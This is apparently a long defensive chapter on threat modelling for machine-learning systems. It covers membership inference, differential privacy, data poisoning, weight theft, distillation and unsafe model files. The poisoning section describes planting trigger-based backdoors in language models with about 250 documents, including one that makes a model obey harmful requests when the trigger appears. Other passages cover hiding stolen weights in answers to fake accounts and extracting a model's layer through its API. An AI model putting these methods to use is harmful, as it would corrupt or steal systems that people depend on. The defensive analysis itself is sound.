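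They then examined data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, according to the researchers' slides, although Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers also identified 100 pages designed to evade the detector, whose creators used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

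This is good evidence that simple methods work against a real system, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excluded any page that had fooled the detector completely. On their last slide about the question, the researchers say they "cannot prove it (yet)".

Their study also shows that researchers measure an attacker's effort poorly, usually by counting queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Both teams relied on their own expertise, not on an optimisation method. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three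 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

A model is also only one part of a product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which uses several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. A spammer must get past every layer and gets no immediate feedback. An attack that needs 1,000 queries against the model alone may have no realistic chance against the whole system.

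*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same criticism to software that detects intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see the weights of such a detector, and its operators do not design it for outsiders to query. The paper therefore treats changing the traffic without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may avoid gradients, but assumes they would run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. On that view, an analyst should check whether a cruder version of an attack would work before rejecting it because the published version uses gradients.

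Practitioners' lack of concern is a poor reason to reject an attack. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The sample is too small to establish much, but if the pattern is real, a team of machine-learning engineers may judge an attack unlikely mostly because they have never had to think about it.

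### Grading the evidence

Three grades are enough to separate attacks that criminals have carried out from those found only in experiments. The examples below of real incidents and deployed systems come from Vassilev and colleagues.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real incident | Someone did it for their own purposes | A man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the ID.me face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud, according to US prosecutors |
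| Deployed system | Researchers did it to a working product | Researchers trained their own copy of ProofPoint's email filter and used what they learned to evade the real one |
| Laboratory | Researchers did it in a simulation or to a model they had set up themselves | Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in simulated federated systems |

The grade applies to an attack on a particular kind of system. In two real cases of data poisoning, spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples that led VirusTotal to misclassify that family of malware. Both services kept learning from material that strangers sent in. A hospital that trains once on its own archive does not learn from such material, so the analyst should not apply the same grade to it.

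Laboratory experiments can also leave out obstacles to an attack. Bitton and colleagues point out that researchers usually work with a fixed dataset on one machine, whereas a production system may check new data automatically, test each retrained model, and try it on a small part of the live traffic before adopting it. A poisoned model has to pass all of these checks, so an analyst who relies on a laboratory result should note which of them the experiment included.

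A low grade does not always mean that an attack is rare, because some attacks leave almost no evidence. A server that copies its clients' updates and analyses them later looks like an honest one from the outside, and membership inference can consist of a few ordinary queries. For attacks that only read information, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of rarity, so the analyst should give more weight to access, cost and payoff. It is stronger evidence for attacks that ruin a model's accuracy, which are much harder to miss.

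### The record for each cell

The analyst writes down the chosen attack in a fixed form, so that other people can check it and compare it with the rest of the grid. This is how the record might look for the integrity of gradients in the hospital system:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and role | Hospital A, which trains on its own X-rays and sends an update |
| Trust boundary and entry point | Between hospital A and the university; the interface that receives updates |
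| What exceeds the role | A reports four times as many images as it has, so its update counts for too much |
| Final harm | The model suits A's scanners and patients, and is less accurate at B and C |
| Access and knowledge | A already sends the count, and needs no knowledge of the other updates |
| Share and duration | One client of three, in every round |
| Cost and payoff | One altered number, at the risk of a broken contract; a model that works better for A |
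| Cheaper route | None found |
| Evidence | Laboratory at best: the effect follows from the averaging formula, but the analyst knows of no incident |
| Existing defences | None; the server accepts the count without checking it |
| Runner-up | A backdoor planted through a crafted update; more harmful, but A has no clear motive |

The false count passes more of the tests than the backdoor, because it needs no special skill and hospital A would benefit from it. An analyst working from a catalogue of attacks would probably have chosen the backdoor. It is still worth recording as the runner-up, because if an intruder took over A's training machine, the motive could change and the backdoor might become the more realistic choice.

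Each entry should be specific enough for someone to dispute. "Malicious client" is too vague because it could mean a hospital, an employee or an intruder, each with different motives and resources. The analyst should also record defences separately from access. If the university limits the count that each hospital can claim, the analyst should list that limit under existing defences and keep the attack in the grid, since a later software change could remove the limit. The analyst scores likelihood and harm later, when ranking all twelve cells.

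### When to write "not exposed"

Some cells have no realistic attack, and inventing one would make the grid less useful. The analyst can write "not exposed" when the system's design leaves nothing to attack. For example, if a company has published its weights for anyone to download, their confidentiality is not exposed because everyone is allowed to read them. Their integrity is still exposed, because someone could distribute an altered copy.

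The entry needs a reason and a condition for reopening it. For the hospital system, the analyst might write, "Confidentiality of predictions: not exposed to outside parties, because individual predictions never leave the hospital. Reopen if a hospital starts sending them to the university for monitoring." This entry is valid only if the analyst has checked for logs and backups held outside the hospital and has decided not to draw a boundary between its departments.

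A lack of known incidents is not a sufficient reason for an empty cell, particularly when the attack would leave no trace. A contract is not sufficient either, because it discourages an attack without removing the access. Query limits are too easy to change, and Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on such settings. If the analyst has looked for an attack and found only implausible ones, the cell should contain the least implausible one and note its weaknesses. If nobody has looked properly, the entry should be "not yet assessed".

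## Attacks on training data

An attacker can breach the confidentiality of training data in two main ways. The first is to copy the data store, which exposes every record in it. The second is membership inference, which reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data.

### Theft of the data store

A thief can take training data using a stolen password, a software flaw or a data store left open, without any knowledge of machine learning. In 2026 intruders broke into Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with contractors who label data and evaluate models' answers, through LiteLLM, a software component used by many other companies. The Next Web (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, reports that the stolen data included 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of recorded interviews and identity documents. Mercor had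 not confirmed the full scope of the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, and OpenAI was investigating whether its proprietary training data was exposed. A laboratory could lose data through a supplier in this way even if no intruder reaches its own machines.

Attackers don't need to break in to steal a training set if it is stored in a folder that anyone can read. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* describes this mistake with user files rather than training data. The folder held 22.72 TB of customers' chats, images and recordings. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded them.

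A list of data sources can be sensitive even if the records themselves are not stolen. Tportal's *Netko je hakirao AI aplikaciju za glazbu*, citing 404 Media, reports that code taken from the music generator Suno in November 2025 shows the company had collected over two million clips from YouTube Music. Suno, which record companies are suing over its training data, says the intruder mostly accessed outdated code.

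The main controls against data theft are encrypting the data, letting few accounts access it and keeping few copies. These controls are limited because the training process has to read the data unencrypted, so anyone who can run code inside that process can read it too. Stealing the data takes more work under federated learning, because a thief has to break into each client separately.

### Membership inference

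The simplest attack, like the insurer's against the hospital's online model, guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model is highly confident about it, but this mistakes easy examples for memorised ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which estimates how confident the model would be about that record if it had been trained on it and if it had not.

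The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half with the record in their training data and half without. Each model gives the record's correct label a probability $p$, which the attacker converts to a score, $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow two bell curves, one for each half. The attacker then queries the real model, computes its score and divides the height of one curve at that score by the height of the other:

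$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the target model gives an unusual X-ray its correct label with probability 0.99, a score of 4.6. Shadow models score 5 on average if they were trained with the X-ray and 2 if they weren't, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The observed score is then about 27 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't. For an easy X-ray, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. The same score would then be slight evidence against membership, with a likelihood ratio of 0.77.

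#### Measuring the attack

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge membership inference attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about any user, but only the first endangers anybody. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

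The simple confidence attack is right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it finds essentially no members, while LiRA finds 8.4% of them. At the same false-positive rate on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, LiRA finds 27.6%.

Those results used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours in total. The attacker also needs similar data, the record's correct label and the target's confidence scores. Limiting queries is a poor defence, because an attacker who queries each photograph only once can still identify 5.6% of members, and a second query with the mirror image raises this to 7.5%. Returning only the winning label would remove the confidence scores that LiRA uses, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that use only labels can work at low false-positive rates.

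In the three-hospital system, hospital B is much better placed than the insurer from the earlier example to test whether a patient's scan was in the training data at A or C. It has its own X-rays, runs the same training program and receives the weights every round. However, it couldn't easily tell from the shared model which of the two hospitals had used the scan.

#### How much of the risk is overfitting

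In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that earlier tests attacked models that were unrealistically overconfident about their training data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as distorting the images in more varied ways and randomly switching off parts of the network. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large public dataset.

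The last two columns below, calculated from their results using Bayes' rule, give the share of the attacker's "member" verdicts that would be correct, depending on how common members are among the records tested.

| Training method | Test accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives | Correct verdicts if half are members | Correct verdicts if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99% | 51% |
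| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 96% | 22% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 84% | 5% |

The final column is more realistic for an insurer testing customers at random, but not for someone who already has good reason to suspect a particular person. Even these figures assume that the attacker achieves the 0.1% rate exactly, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that thresholds chosen from shadow models often miss it.

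On this dataset the protection does not reduce accuracy, so an operator has little reason not to use it. But it offers no guarantee, and unusual records remain a concern. Carlini and colleagues added mislabelled photographs to a training set and found their presence much easier to detect than that of ordinary photographs. An operator can't simply find the exposed records and remove them, because Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates change considerably from one run to the next.

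Large language models seem harder to attack this way. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. When each model read its training text only once, at the common ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time. The figure reached 75% for a model trained on about a seventh as much text. For a model of the same size trained on the full amount, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents were members, compared with half of the documents in the whole pool. The researchers could not recover the text of any of those 713 members with realistic effort.

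I would usually put theft in the grid and rank membership inference second, because theft gives the attacker far more information and has happened repeatedly. The order should change when the attacker can reach only the finished model, or when being in the dataset is itself the secret, as in a study of HIV patients.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A procedure has this property with parameter $\varepsilon$ if adding, removing or replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The attacker's verdict depends on the trained model, so the same limit applies to the verdict. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the resulting bound:

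$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which pure differential privacy sets to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1% false positives, no attack can find more than 2.7% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the formula gives a useless limit of over 100%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives a tighter version that also sets a minimum on the share of members the attacker misses, but this only lowers the limit to 99.97%.

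*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the guarantee as a limit on the attacker's belief. The odds that the record is a member can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Most true positives at 1% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

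These limits describe the best possible attack against the worst possible procedure, and real attacks may do much worse. Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training with a guarantee too weak to be meaningful in theory can still stop LiRA at low false-positive rates. One reason may be that differential privacy protects a record even from someone who knows all the others. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who faces a training set drawn at random from a pool twice its size. It proves that some procedures limit this attacker to at most two correct guesses in three, even though they have no finite $\varepsilon$. An operator who relies on a large $\varepsilon$ is therefore relying on experiments and should not present the number as a guarantee.

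The allowance $\delta$ also matters. A procedure that publishes a record once in a million runs can satisfy the definition with $\delta$ of one in a million, but in that run the attacker is certain that the record was in the training data. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) finds that when $\delta$ is above zero, there is no general limit on how accurate an attacker can be when concluding that a record was in the training data, unless the attacker reaches that conclusion often enough.

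The analyst should check what counts as one record in a differential privacy guarantee. If the training data includes twelve X-rays from one patient and the guarantee covers single X-rays with $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for the patient weakens to $\varepsilon = 12$. The usual training method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, which requires more computation and reduces accuracy. The cap also limits what the model can learn from rare cases, which may be the ones doctors most need help with.

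### Poisoned examples

Anyone who can write to the data between its source and the training process can poison it. In label flipping, the attacker changes an example's label but not the example itself. A dishonest labelling firm might mark 200 X-rays of pneumonia as healthy, and the model would learn to miss similar cases. Marshall and colleagues give the example of submitting antivirus software as malware, so that a detector trained on submissions blocks it. A second reader can catch a flipped label by looking at the example.

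Clean-label poisoning is designed to pass that check. The attacker slightly alters some healthy X-rays, which keep their correct label, until the model's internal features for them resemble those of one particular diseased X-ray. Training on the altered images then makes the model more likely to classify the diseased one as healthy. The attacker usually needs the model, or a good imitation of it, to design the alterations.

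To plant a backdoor, the attacker might add a small white square to some X-rays and label them healthy. The model learns that the square means "healthy" but behaves normally without it, so it still scores well on ordinary accuracy tests. To use the backdoor, someone must later put the square on an image that the model will read. In the hospital system, this means crossing a second trust boundary, into the image archive, so the grid entry should name both crossings.

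#### How many examples an attacker needs

For models trained on web pages, write access is easy to get. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

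Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

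The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the dilution of the poisoned documents.

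The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The count is more useful to an analyst than the percentage, because a contributor who could never supply 0.1% of a web-scale dataset may easily supply 250 pages. But the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiments don't show that the pages would get past a developer's filters. The models were also small by current standards, and the behaviours were simple. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened one backdoor, and the study did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. An analyst shouldn't apply the figure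 of 250 to a pneumonia classifier, which is a different kind of model trained on a different kind of data.

#### Controls against poisoning

Marshall and colleagues recommend watching for daily shifts in the data and discarding new examples if training on them makes the model worse. These checks suit crude label flipping but not a backdoor planted with 250 documents, which leaves ordinary accuracy intact and uses too few documents to noticeably shift any average. Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee weakens with each added document. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for one document becomes $\varepsilon = 250$ for 250 documents.

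The main control is therefore a record of where each example came from. It lets the operator remove everything from a bad source and retrain, but only after someone has noticed the problem. It is also weak in federated learning, where the server never sees the examples, so the university must rely on hospital A to check its own labels.

### Losing the data

An intruder with permission to delete or overwrite files can erase a dataset, or encrypt it and demand payment. Criminals already extort hospitals this way. The attack does the most damage before or during training. A finished model keeps working, but the operator may be unable to retrain it.

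Access to training data can also end without an intruder. The Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN had a large Dutch-language dataset taken offline because it contained illegal copies of tens of thousands of books, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Stichting BREIN treedt op tegen grote Nederlandstalige AI-dataset* reports. The dataset's maker also told BREIN who had received it, and the foundation began investigating which models had used it. The confidentiality breach at Mercor interrupted Meta's supply of training data because Meta paused its work with the company, a pause that a spokesman confirmed in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

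A rights holder who enforces a claim or a patient who withdraws consent is not an attacker, because their role allows them to withhold the data. The analyst should still record that the system depends on this data, because the model loses it just as it would in an attack.

#### Why it matters whose data is missing

In a federated system, a client can remove its data by leaving. Suppose the three hospitals hold 10,000 X-rays in total, and hospital C has 1,000 of them, including every X-ray of an infant. If 1,000 X-rays disappear at random, each group of patients keeps about 90% of its examples. Random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it grows by about 5% (a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.9}$). If C leaves instead, the model has no X-rays of infants to learn from, and the adult X-rays may be a poor substitute.

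Carlini and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that unusual examples affect a trained model much more than typical ones, which other examples can largely replace. They studied single photographs, so their result supports the explanation but does not show how much accuracy a model would lose if a group were missing.

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss of accuracy on one group. If infants are a tenth of patients and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points. The university may not see even that drop, because C's test images are no longer available once C leaves. An intruder could cause the same loss by deleting only the infants' X-rays. Every remaining record would pass an integrity check, so the operator also needs a protected count of records for each group.

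The main control is a backup that can't be reached from the account that can delete the original, with regular tests that it can be restored. Each backup is also another copy that could be stolen. In a federated system each hospital has to keep its own backup, since a central copy would defeat the purpose of federation. Backups don't help if C decides to leave. The university can keep the last weights trained with C's data, but further training may erode what the model learned from them. Hayes and colleagues found that examples seen early in training were generally harder to detect afterwards, which suggests that models partly forget them. A contract that requires notice would give the university time to find another hospital that treats infants.

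## Attacks on model weights

A single file of weights holds everything a model has learned from its training data, and a copy of that file works as well as the original. An attacker can copy the file, or can query the model and try to rebuild it from its outputs.

### Copying the file

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. An intruder who can send data out at 1 Gbit/s can copy it in about 19 minutes, and may finish before anyone reads the first alert. At 1 Mbit/s, the same copy takes about 13 days.

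Operators can use this difference by limiting outgoing traffic. A server has to hold usable weights in memory to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server can read them, but the limit makes them slow to remove. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service receives 10 pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 KB, so a million users need 30 GB a day, which averages 2.8 Mbit/s.

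An intruder who filled that link would cut off the real users. Brown and colleagues consider a more careful one, who opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to them. If $M$ is the size of the weights, $c$ the factor by which the intruder compresses them, $E$ the data sent to each user per day, $N$ the number of fake users and $s$ the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, the theft takes

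$$T = \frac{M}{c\,E\,N\,s}\ \text{days}$$

Suppose 10,000 of the million users are fake and a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. The intruder then gets 30 MB a day and needs nearly 13 years to extract the uncompressed 140 GB of weights.

Compression weakens this protection. Operators compress models only as far as they still run efficiently. A thief can compress a stolen model further, because extra training can repair it later. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

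At that ratio, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to about 10 GB. The 13-year transfer would take 11 months, and the 13-day transfer at 1 Mbit/s would take 22 hours. If the operator has a 5% chance of noticing the thief on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing at 1 Mbit/s rises from 51% to 95%.

The compression ratio for a large model is less certain. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals rather than on a test of the repaired model.

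Limiting the total amount of outgoing data is a stronger defence than limiting its speed, which only delays theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves a data centre, no thief can take more than 10 GB, whatever the method. But the compressed copy above is roughly 10 GB, so an operator should set the limit below the size of the smallest useful copy. The paper proposes compressing the model's text answers, which shrink more easily than weights, so that legitimate use fits under a tighter limit.

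Traffic limits don't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and they don't protect a backup stored elsewhere. They are also of little use in federated learning, because Hospital A already receives the pneumonia model's weights and could pass them on. Meta had a similar problem in 2023. It offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the model appeared on a public file-sharing network within about a week.

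#### How much protection to buy

The usual reference on securing model weights is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular, the report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors. The report estimates which attackers could use each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defines five security levels.

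Work in 2026 has concentrated on the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for that level, meant to plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres that would meet the same level, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND considers these data centres buildable with proven technology, but they need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

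Three hospitals with a pneumonia model don't need any of this, but they do need to know which of the 38 attack vectors a criminal could carry out, since a criminal is the outsider they are most likely to face.

Even the strictest traffic limit won't protect the know-how behind a model, because a better training method may fit in an email. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers that problem separately and leaves each organisation to weigh an insight's value against the cost of protecting it.

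### Solving for the weights

A user with no access to the file can sometimes calculate the weights. Take a linear model with 10 inputs:

$$y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10}x_{10}$$

A linear model with ten inputs has 11 unknowns: the ten weights and the constant $b$. The attacker first sends ten zeros, and the model returns $b$. Next the attacker sets $x_1$ to 1 and leaves the other inputs at zero, and the model returns $b + w_1$. If the two answers are 0.3 and 0.8, then $w_1$ is 0.5. Nine more queries of the same kind give the remaining weights, so 11 queries recover the model exactly. Other sets of 11 queries also work, as long as their equations are linearly independent.

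Rounding the answers protects the weights less if an attacker can choose large inputs. If the service rounds to two decimal places, each recovered weight may be wrong by up to 0.01. Using an input of 100 instead of 1 reduces that maximum error to 0.0001.

The method also works on a simple classifier that returns a probability, because the formula $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ turns the probability back into the weighted sum. If the service returns only the winning label, the attacker has to search for the inputs at which the label changes, which takes many more queries.

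A deep network has far more unknowns than a linear model, and its output is not a linear function of its input. Many different sets of weights also produce identical answers, for example if two internal units swap places, so queries can't reveal which set the operator has. Queries may still expose parts of the network. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of commercial language models through their ordinary APIs (the interfaces through which programs send queries).

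One attack targets the last layer of a language model, which multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If the list has 1,024 numbers, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of the matrix, however large the vocabulary. With enough lists of scores, an attacker can count the columns and recover them, up to a linear transformation that doesn't affect the model's outputs.

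"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the exact hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. These models are now old, and one layer is not enough to run any of them, but the result is still a reason for an API to return no more detail in its token scores than users need.

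### Training a copy on the answers

Most attackers want a model that does the same job as the target, and they can get one without knowing any of its weights. They send the target many inputs, save its answers, and train their own model to reproduce them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

A copy made through the prediction service has its own weights and often a different design. It may fail where the original succeeds, and it doesn't reliably inherit the original's safeguards. The attack still belongs under the confidentiality of weights, because it gives the attacker much of what only a holder of the weights should have.

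#### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

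In September the company reported further campaigns by seven laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these counts for five of them:

| Accused laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
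| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. A busy automated customer might send as many, so a per-account limit strict enough to block this traffic would also annoy real users. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Query limits also can't stop a laboratory from buying transcripts of other people's conversations. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude.

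Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its attributions. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) gives them some official support. In it, the US agencies accuse six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. They date the campaigns to late 2024 at the latest, and the models they list include GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

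The number of exchanges is good evidence that companies attempt distillation on a huge scale, but it doesn't show what share of a rival model's ability came from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number a crude measure, since researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make the student worse. Brown and colleagues note that copies made through queries usually fall well short of the original. Anthropic, however, reports that distillation gave significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

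#### Controls on distillation

A single question from a distiller looks harmless, so operators search for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic also asks suspicious accounts to verify their identity. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model.

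Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests newer methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, specifies that this reduction is in reasoning tokens extracted, and adds a claimed false-positive rate below 0.1%. Both figures come from Anthropic itself. A distiller can still train on the final answers, which the service must deliver in full to be useful.

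The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An analyst should be careful with this advice, because an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would unknowingly receive worse answers. The operator would then be protecting the confidentiality of the weights by reducing the integrity of predictions, and should record that threat to integrity in its own cell.

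### Replacing or altering a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone with write access to its storage location can replace it. In the hospital system, the backup service has this access. An altered backup has no effect until the university restores it, possibly months later and in a hurry.

A crude replacement of the weights would show up in the next accuracy test. A more careful attacker takes the real weights, trains in a backdoor that the test will miss, and puts them back. A supplier can add such a backdoor before delivery without breaking into anything.

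Fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are strong laboratory evidence that fine-tuning can plant a backdoor in a model. Buyers of the model can't simply test for the backdoor, because they don't know the trigger.

### Model files that run code

An attacker can use a model file to attack the computer that opens it. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. If an attacker adds a command, the computer runs it while loading the file, before the model makes any predictions. Python's documentation warns users never to open pickle files from sources they don't trust.

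An attacker only needs to get someone to load a malicious weights file to gain whatever access the loading program has. On a training worker, this usually includes the data, the weights and the gradients. One file can therefore expose three rows of the grid, and the analyst should record the data and gradient rows as consequences of this entry.

The best control against code hidden in a model file is a format that can hold only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also block arbitrary functions in a pickle file from running by default. A team that must open an old file can convert it on an isolated machine with no network connection. None of these measures protects against a backdoor in the weights, because a safe format still stores the numbers that encode it.

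### Single-bit changes

An attacker may need to change only one bit. The common 16-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction, and the value of an ordinary positive number is

$$2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

For 0.5, the exponent field $e$ is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the fraction $f$ is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. The same flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, a change too small to notice.

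In bfloat16, another 16-bit format popular for training, the exponent has eight bits, and flipping the top one changes 0.5 to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A single weight that large can outweigh everything else its layer computes. Faulty hardware can flip bits by accident, and an attacker who shares the machine can sometimes flip them on purpose, which is a risk in the multi-tenant cluster.

A bit flip in one worker's weights can affect every worker in a data-parallel cluster. The worker computes its gradient with the damaged weight, and the all-reduce then mixes that gradient into the next update on every worker. However, all workers should hold identical weights, so the operator can periodically compare a short fingerprint of each copy and find the one that differs. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips before they do harm.

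### What a signature proves

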